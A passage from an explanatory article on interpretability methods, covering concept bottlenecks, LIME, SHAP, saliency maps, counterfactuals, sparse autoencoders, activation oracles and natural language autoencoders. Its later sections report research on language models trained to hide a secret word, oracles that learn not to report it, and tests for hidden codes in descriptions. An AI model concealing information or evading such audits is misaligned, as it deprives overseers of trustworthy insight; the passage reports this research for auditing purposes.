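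The exact value of a score, such as 0.83, may also carry information about the image that has nothing to do with brown dots. The final layer will use that information if it improves accuracy. Researchers call this leakage, and it can preserve a model's full accuracy even when its "concepts" mean nothing. To see why, let **a** be the network's activation, the list of *n* numbers that it has computed from the image, and suppose that the original network decides by computing *V***a**, where *V* is a table of weights. Replace the concepts with *K* random mixtures of those numbers, **c** = *W***a**, where *W* is a random table of weights. If *K* is at least *n*, there is almost always a table *U* that undoes the mixing, so that *U***c** = **a**. A final layer with weights *VU* then gives exactly the original answers.

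Developers can test whether the concept names matter by replacing them with random words, rebuilding the model, and checking whether accuracy falls. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on photographs of 200 bird species. One existing method matched the opaque model's accuracy with random words, using only one or two of them per prediction. The method had looked for each concept only in pictures of the species that concept was supposed to describe, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species. When the researchers had each concept labelled across all the pictures, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random words.

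Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision makes leakage harder. De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions they need to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three make up 96%, so the count is 3. A low count also keeps the explanation short enough to read, but it does not eliminate leakage, since models built on random words still did far better than chance.

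*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) measures how much of the effect on a model's output passes through the concepts that are active in an image. On bird photographs, the figure was 41.6% for a standard concept bottleneck and 91.3% for a design in which absent concepts contribute nothing to the answer. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of the concept labels would have missed the difference.

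### Extracting concepts from a trained model

Concepts that experts choose in advance may be irrelevant to the task or impossible to learn from the data. Developers often use language models to generate concepts, which have included "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin. De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, instead start with an opaque model that already does the task and look for the concepts it has learned. In related work, other researchers have extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

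The method has four steps:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the opaque model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given image. Ideally, each number responds to one recognisable pattern.
2. GPT-4.1, a model that handles both images and text, looks at ten images that strongly trigger a pattern and ten that do not, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
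4. The researchers train a new layer to predict those marks, and a final layer to decide from the predictions.

The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what the pattern represents. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in the largest experiment.

The table gives the percentage of right answers when about five concepts account for nearly all of each decision:

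| Images | Opaque model | Extracted concepts | Best earlier bottleneck in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 76.67 | 73.70 | 69.12 |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 79.37 | 72.75 | 64.55 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 76.15 | 72.18 | 62.20 |

The extracted concepts recover much of the accuracy that earlier bottlenecks lost. The remaining loss is largest for skin lesions, where mistakes matter most. In 1,000 lesions, the readable model would get about 66 more wrong. Allowing more concepts per decision reduces the loss, but on the bird photographs, real concepts did little better than random words once each decision could use ten. Some of the recovered accuracy therefore probably comes from leakage.

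In return, a doctor gets a chance to catch some of those errors. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, mainly because it had scored the image highly for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist who looked at the lesion and saw no such nests would have had good reason to override the model. It would take an experiment with dermatologists to show whether they would catch enough errors to make up for the 66.

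The concept names can also be wrong. Some minor concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting that marked the skin around the mole. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to check whether such a model has learned the intended concept or something that merely occurs alongside it.

### A self-driving car that decides from named concepts

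Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have put a concept bottleneck into a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes how they modified a neural network that plans the car's route over the next few seconds. The original network generates 146 possible paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the path with the highest score. The researchers replaced the scoring layer with one layer that rates concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and another that scores each path from those ratings alone. They trained the new layers both to recognise the concepts and to copy the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the resulting system, CW-Net, performed within 1% of the original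 on every measure.

On a private track, a safety driver watched the concept ratings on a dashboard. The researchers did not script the surprises, and the paper describes three:

- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed "close to another vehicle". He moved the car away from some parked cars, and it drove on.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place anyway.
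- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver grew wary and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. The engineers later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had been braking the car.

In the cone case, the explanation accurately reflected the planner's reasoning but described the road incorrectly. Such an explanation lets a driver spot the error, provided that he can see the road for himself. The cyclist case is the most valuable because good behaviour had hidden a dangerous fault. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the explanations revealed that fault, but according to the paper they only made the driver suspicious, and the engineers found the cause afterwards.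 The parked-car case is weaker evidence for the design because the team used a version in which the concept ratings ran alongside the planner and did not affect its decisions.

The ratings were poor. On average across concepts, the system detected 77% of real instances, but only 23% of its detections were correct. For cyclists, a combined measure of the two was close to zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly recognised concept is informative because it may reveal something the planner has failed to learn. That is sometimes true, but a driver who sees a low cyclist rating cannot tell whether the planner is ignoring the cyclist or the rating is wrong.

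If eight or ten ratings reproduce the planner's driving almost perfectly despite often being wrong about the concepts they name, their exact values may well also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. The paper is right to call the ratings causally faithful in the sense that they determine which path the car takes, but their names may not accurately describe the information they carry. Retraining the system with scrambled concept labels would help settle this.

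Two online studies tested whether the display helps other people. In the first, 9 Motional employees and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track incidents, first without the explanations and then with them. Their understanding of why the car had acted improved in 8 cases among the employees and 27 among the public. No group watched the recordings twice without explanations, so it is unclear how much people would have improved just by watching again.

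In the second study, 51 people saw the concept ratings and a comparison group of 48 saw the car's speed and steering. In surprising situations, those with the ratings were better at saying what the car would do next, by 0.6 standard deviations, and why it had acted, by 1.0. In ordinary situations, they were worse at saying why, by about 0.5, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clips came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove the car for safety reasons. The researchers chose moments when the human driving happened to resemble the planner's mistakes, so participants were explaining the behaviour of a car that the planner had not controlled.

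Momchil Tomov of Motional says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps". A planner with fewer faults would give the display fewer chances to prove useful. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, citing the project's website, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. Nobody has yet shown that drivers can read the ratings early enough to prevent a crash.

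## Explaining a model by its inputs

A hospital that buys its alarm from a supplier usually cannot rebuild it as a points list, but it can still feed the alarm different readings and watch how the output changes. Several widely used methods do this systematically, explaining one output at a time without changing the model. Most of them are feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the output. Rudin's objection that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere applies to these methods too. Developers therefore need to know where each method tends to go wrong and how to detect it.

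### Local surrogate models

A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to that neighbourhood:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
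2. Switch parts off at random, thousands of times, and run the original model on each altered version.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a short weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, and show the user the parts that count most.

The fourth step looks for the sum *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for the altered version *z*, *z*′ is the list of parts left on, and π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) is the weight of a version at distance *D*. The developer chooses σ, which sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and the number of parts to show.

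Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-back posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the pneumonia model, the held-back cases had the same quirk, so testing on them did not expose the problem, but anyone who reads English can see from LIME's explanation that "Posting" is a bad reason.

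LIME can only measure the effect of the parts of an input that it switches off. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal that. The fit may also be poor when the model's output curves sharply near the case, though the software can measure and display the fit. Because LIME alters the input at random, a second run on the same case may give a different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations are themselves uncertain. Running the method twice is an easy way to see some of that uncertainty.

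### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into SHAP, probably the best-known feature attribution method. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes in the output.

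Suppose the hospital alarm puts a patient's risk at 40%, and that it would give these figures with less information:

| Readings the alarm has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Breathing rate only | 20% |
| Lactate only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If breathing rate comes first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 40 − 20 = 20. If lactate comes first, it adds 6 and breathing rate then adds 24. SHAP averages the two orders. Breathing rate gets (10 + 24)/2 = 17 points and lactate gets (6 + 20)/2 = 13, which together make up the 30-point rise. For *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

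φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The factorials count how often each set comes first when the inputs arrive in random order.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing credit among a model's inputs meets three requirements. The credits must add up to the output, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These requirements are reasonable for dividing credit, but a nurse rarely needs to do that.

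Without the breathing rate, the alarm's figure is 16%, not the 23% she might expect from subtracting breathing's 17 points. Breathing adds 10 points by itself and lactate adds 6. The other 14 come from having both, and SHAP splits those equally. An alarm in which breathing always added 17 points and lactate always added 13 would produce the same two credits. Even the 16% is an average over patients with all sorts of breathing rates, so it isn't the risk with normal breathing. To find the risk at 16 breaths a minute, someone has to run the alarm with that rate.

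The credits describe how the alarm calculated its score, not what is happening in the patient's body, so they also don't show which reading to treat. A sedative that slowed her breathing, for example, might lower the score while making her worse.

SHAP also needs a way to run the alarm without a reading. The software usually substitutes values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. It may then pair this patient's breathing rate of 30 with the lactate of someone resting comfortably, a combination that may not appear in the alarm's training data. The developer can instead draw lactate values only from patients who breathe equally fast, but then an input the alarm doesn't use can get credit because it is correlated with one the alarm does use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also notes that computing exact SHAP values requires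 every combination of inputs, which is over a billion for 30 inputs, so software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where even exact SHAP values mislead. The model has two on/off inputs. When the first is on, the output is 1 whatever the second is. When the first is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if it is off. In the case being explained, both inputs are on, so the first alone guarantees the output of 1. The expected output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with the first known, and 1.25 with the second known. The first input therefore gets (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, and the second gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. SHAP correctly measures how far each input moves the average, but an operator who took 0 to mean "irrelevant" would dismiss the input that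 guarantees the output and credit one that makes no difference in this case.

The proposed repair, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes *v*(*S*) to 1 if the inputs in *S* are enough to guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. Nobody has found a fast way to compute these scores exactly, and for complex models the tool checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. The paper also compares the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was zero for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of irises, so the paper's claim of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. The comparison shows that the tools differ, but it doesn't test whether operators would do better with nuSHAP.

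### Heat maps

For images, software usually shows the explanation as a heat map, also called a saliency map, with bright colours over the regions that counted most towards the model's answer. The simplest map shows the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*ⱼ, which is how fast the score *S* for the chosen answer changes as pixel *j* gets brighter.

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. In the alarm's example unit, a slightly higher lactate changes nothing for a patient with a breathing rate of 16 and a lactate of 1, but a lactate of 4 would switch the unit on. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image **x̄**, often completely black, and adding up the gradients on the way from there to the real image:

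creditⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(**x̄** + α(**x** − **x̄**))/∂*x*ⱼ dα

The first factor is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. A black spot on the skin therefore gets no credit with a black baseline, even if the model diagnosed melanoma because of it, but could get a lot with a white one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to unstated choices, including the baseline and the use of altered inputs unlike any real case, and proposes that papers report these choices. Unless a paper reports its baseline, a reader can't tell what the map compares the image with.

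Grad-CAM looks inside the network. A late layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids of activations, *A*ᵏ, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds up the results and discards anything negative:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

It then stretches the small map over the image, so a blob that looks smooth and precise may come from a grid of only 10 by 10 cells.

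### Testing whether a heat map depends on the model

A map that highlights the bird in a photograph is weak evidence of how a model works, because a person who knew nothing about the model would highlight the bird too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot be showing what the network learned.

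Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they travel back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers the researchers had reset. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative credit disappeared, but the bird's outline stayed visible after much of the network was random because the method multiplies by the input. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a trained model.

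Later work is less critical of individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the weight test, but as one diagnostic among others, and acknowledges the test's shortcomings.

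Passing the test also does little to show that a map will help anyone catch errors. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps changed completely when the researchers reset the final layer. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders or the edge of the film, and checked whether this separated right flags from wrong ones.

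Chest-centred maps mostly did not distinguish right flags from wrong ones. The researchers compared pairs of one right and one wrong flag from the more conventional of the two networks. At the training hospital, the right flag had the more chest-centred map in 48.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance, while the network's confidence was higher for the right flag in 64.6%. In Hanoi the figures were 61.8% and 68.5%. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it to 50.3%. Adding the map measure to a detector tuned at the training hospital made the detector worse in Hanoi.

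This is probably because a network that wrongly reports pneumonia has usually responded to something in the lungs that resembles it, so the map highlights the lungs whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The measure was coarse, however. A radiologist would check whether the highlighted area covered a real lesion, and the researchers did not test radiologists. Their result is stronger evidence against a simple automatic check than against a benefit to skilled readers.

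### When methods disagree about one case

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the output. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed people either handling disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

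Two explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong. Suppose an alarm's score is 0.2*b* + 1.5*c*, where *b* is breathing rate and *c* is lactate. The average patient has a breathing rate of 16 and a lactate of 1, and this patient has 36 and 3. The gradient is 0.2 for breathing and 1.5 for lactate, so lactate ranks first. SHAP multiplies each weight by the input's distance from the average, which gives 0.2 × 20 = 4 for breathing and 1.5 × 2 = 3 for lactate, so breathing ranks first. The gradient compares the effects of a one-unit change in each input, while SHAP explains why this patient scores above average. If a screen labels either figure "importance", operators can't tell which of these it shows.

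*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. That would make the tools less confusing, but the methods can still mislead when they agree.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper kind of instability. If lactate and blood acidity rise together, two training runs on the same records may produce equally accurate alarms, one relying mainly on lactate and the other on acidity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging over a collection of models as a remedy. A hospital could use that average to learn which readings matter for predicting deterioration in general, but it would be less useful for finding out what the particular alarm on the ward had done.

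### The impossibility results

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the output being explained and the baseline output. Linearity means that in an additive model, each input gets the credit that its own curve would earn alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that these properties, which people often take as signs of reliability, do not help people work out how a flexible model would respond to a change in its inputs.

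Suppose an alarm has lactate as its only input, its average output is 10%, and its output for this patient is 40%. Completeness requires lactate to get 30 points of credit, whether the risk keeps climbing with lactate, has peaked and is about to fall, or is flat at this point. The credit therefore doesn't show which way the risk would move if lactate changed.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. A user looks at an input's credit and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near this case, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

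specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a coin toss can match. The proof works by changing how the model treats patients far from this one. That can shift the credit to any value while leaving the model's behaviour near this patient untouched.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and his co-authors trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the credits could be used to tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The theorem does not cover models restricted to simple forms, and all these methods work on a purely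 linear model.

The paper's remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. This can take many runs, and in one example, checking whether a model was sensitive to any of ten pixels took roughly 20,000, under an assumption about how abruptly the output could change. But a nurse needs only one run to see what risk the model would predict for a patient if their lactate were 2.

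### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the result of a direct query in words, such as "the alarm would not have sounded if lactate had been 2.1." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements to help people understand, contest or alter automated decisions. Formally, a counterfactual for a case **x** is a changed case **c** that gets a different answer from the model, *f*(**c**) ≠ *f*(**x**). Software normally searches for the **c** closest to **x**.

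Suppose the alarm sounds whenever 0.2*b* + 1.5*c* exceeds 8, where *b* is the patient's breathing rate and *c* is the lactate level. A patient with a breathing rate of 24 and a lactate of 3 scores 9.3. The alarm would have stayed silent with a lactate of 2.1, with a breathing rate of 17, or with a breathing rate of 20 and a lactate of 2.6. Which of these is closest to the patient's actual readings depends on how many breaths the developer counts as equal to a millimole of lactate. A nurse who sees only the first alternative will probably conclude that lactate caused the alarm.

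Showing several counterfactuals reduces that risk. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes DiCE, which returns a varied set and avoids impossible changes, and FACE, which looks for changes a person could achieve. Counterfactuals from either method are still not medical advice, because lowering the lactate reading would silence the alarm but leave the patient with whatever illness had raised it.

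### Choosing a method

| Method | Worth using when | Poor guide to |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A developer is hunting for suspicious words or inputs and will test each one afterwards | Behaviour far from the case |
| SHAP | Someone wants to account for the gap between this score and a stated average | What would happen if a reading changed |
| Heat map | A developer suspects that an image model uses a label, ruler or border | Whether a particular diagnosis is right |
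| Counterfactual | An operator wants to know how close the case was to a different answer | The only cause, or what to treat |

LIME and heat maps are most useful for generating hypotheses, because a developer can test a hypothesis by experiment and loses only time if it is wrong. An operator in the middle of a shift cannot run such experiments, so counterfactuals are usually safer for her because the software can confirm each one before showing it.

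### Checking an explanation before operators see it

A developer who wants to put any of these explanations on the nurse's screen can test the method in three steps:

1. **Randomise the model.** Copy the alarm, reset its weights layer by layer, and recompute the explanations for the same patients. Compare the signs and rankings numerically, since maps that look alike can differ. If the explanations barely change, drop the method. A hospital without access to the weights will need the supplier to do this.
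2. **Remove the credited inputs.** Replace the top-ranked readings with ordinary values and see how far the risk moves. Then do the same with an equal number of readings picked at random. The first change should be clearly larger.
3. **Plant a known shortcut.** Add a meaningless bed code to the training records, make it match deterioration in most of them, and train a copy of the alarm. Change the code to confirm that the copy really uses it, then see whether the explanation puts it near the top. Repeat with random bed codes, which should get almost no credit.

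The second step can make a good explanation look wrong. If lactate and acidity carry the same information, removing either one may change little. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) says evaluators often overlook this, and proposes removing the lowest-ranked inputs first to see how many can go before the output changes much. Removing inputs also creates unusual cases, such as an X-ray with a grey square in it, and the model may react to the square. Krishna and her co-authors describe an alternative called Remove and Retrain, which trains the model again without the credited inputs. This avoids the unusual cases, but the retrained model may learn to use other inputs, so the result is weaker evidence about the alarm already on the ward.

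The planted shortcut is the most informative step because the developer knows the right answer. It is also an easy test, since a bed code that almost determines the output is much easier to find than a faint pattern spread over forty readings. If the nurse's task is to spot false alarms, the developer should also compare the explanations with the alarm's own confidence, which outperformed the heat maps on chest X-rays and is very easy to display.

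## Translating a network's internal activity into words

Feature attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's output to its inputs but leave out what happens in between. This omission matters more for a language model, a network that reads and writes text, than for an alarm with a few dozen readings. Suppose the hospital replaces its alarm with a language model that reads each patient's notes and writes either "call a doctor" or "no action needed". A developer might delete words from the notes and find that removing "fever" changes the answer. She still would not know whether the network had linked the fever to an infection or to a drug the patient was taking.

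The network may hold that information in its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. Researchers have built a series of tools to turn these lists into something a person can recognise.

### Sparse autoencoders

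A single number in an activation rarely stands for one thing. According to a common hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than numbers to represent them with, so each number takes part in many concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used on image models, try to separate them by writing each activation **h** as a sum of a few learned patterns, called features. Training minimises

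‖**h** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where **d**ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength in this activation, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second grows with the strengths of the features in use, so the cheapest solution leaves most of them at zero.

This formula doesn't reward features for making sense to people, so a person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards from the passages where it is strongest. To check a name, researchers test how well it predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a name can pass this test by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the feature responds to. If a feature named "infection" actually responds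 to the names of antibiotics, the name will seem right until the feature fails to activate for a patient with an untreated infection.

Even a well-named feature may contribute little to the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", which it should complete with "Mary". Some features were far more active for one name than for any other. Switching one off lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 for the right name. With fifteen such features off at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of the test sentences. The fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the network probably represented the name elsewhere too. Someone who saw the "Mary" feature become active would have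 overestimated its effect on the answer, though this was a small model doing a simple task.

### Attribution graphs

Unlike a list of active features, an attribution graph shows how one feature led to another, by estimating how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. Šekrst and Geld recount the best-known example, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin".

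The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had simply memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

To draw the graph, the researchers had to train a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model. The graph therefore explains the substitute, and it holds for Claude only as far as the two work alike. The swap partly protects against a mismatch because the researchers took the new answer from Claude itself. A graph that badly misrepresented Claude would tend to predict changes that did not appear.

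### Activation oracles

A trained researcher still has to interpret features and graphs. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracles by training copies of the model under study on about a million examples with known answers. The questions included what instructions the model had received, whether a review was favourable, and which words came just before the activation.

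The oracle's prompt contains placeholders, and at each one the software adds the activation under study, **v**, to the oracle's own activation, **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v**/‖**v**‖

The scaling gives **v** the same length as **h**, so that activations from different sources arrive at a size the oracle can handle.

Karvonen's team tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty copies of one model had each been trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on a single high-end processor. But the oracle often guessed wrong, and it usually gave an answer even when it had little information.

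An operator could tolerate wrong answers if she knew which ones to doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to identify them in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. Their four oracles correctly named the secret word a model was hiding in 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. When the hidden word was "blue", for example, one oracle rated both a right answer and a wrong answer at 100. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better. In the "blue" example, this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

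The most accurate method was to give the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compare the probability it assigned to each. For the hospital, this suggests replacing open questions with a fixed list, such as infection, bleeding, dehydration and drug reaction, though the list would have to include the right answer. Torrielli and colleagues also cite tests by Jakkli and others, who found that about half of the free-text answers from published oracles were too generic to check.

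An oracle can also fail to report something that it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a particular word. In the clearest set of results, an ordinary oracle recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. (These figures are not comparable with the 21% above, because the models and prompts were different.) The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to output it. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the experiment covered only five words. Even so, an auditor should not take an oracle's failure to report a hidden aim as evidence that there is none.

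This much training may not be necessary. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations together with the passages that had produced them. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up the closest matches, names their common theme, subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again. This procedure identified the main themes of a passage better than both a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. It did poorly on legislation until the researchers added some legal documents to the store, which took no retraining. A person can also read the retrieved passages to check whether the theme fits them.

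### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, and for most activations nobody knows the right description. To get around this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, May 2026).

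The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation **h** takes the place of one token, and it writes a description *z* of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads *z*, but never sees **h** or the original text, and produces its own list of numbers, AR(*z*). It contains only the layers up to the one that **h** came from. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both parts to minimise

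*L* = E[‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²]

which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. They report the result as the share of variance recovered, 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The two parts learn differently. The reconstructor learns as the hospital alarm did, by small changes to its weights that reduce the error. This does not work for the verbalizer, because a choice of words cannot be made slightly larger or smaller. It learns by reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward:

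1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation.
3. Each description earns the reward −‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖², so a smaller error means a higher reward.
4. The training procedure makes the better descriptions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In principle, the verbalizer could earn high rewards by writing gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. In early experiments, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Two measures keep the text in English. Before the reinforcement learning begins, both parts train on summaries written by another Claude model, which had instructions to list what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. This warm start alone recovers 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The second measure is a penalty on drifting away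 from the warm-started verbalizer's style. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p*(*w*) log[*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)]

where *p*(*w*) is the verbalizer's current probability of writing token *w* next and *q*(*w*) is the probability it gave that token after the warm start. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge.

Each description must be shorter than 500 tokens, so the verbalizer cannot copy out a long text in full, although it sometimes quotes sentences. To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

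### What it has found

The finished systems recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in the internal activity of three Claude models. This figure measures how closely the activity reconstructed from a description matches the original, not how many of the description's statements are true.

A rhyme gave a more direct test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference **Δ** between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

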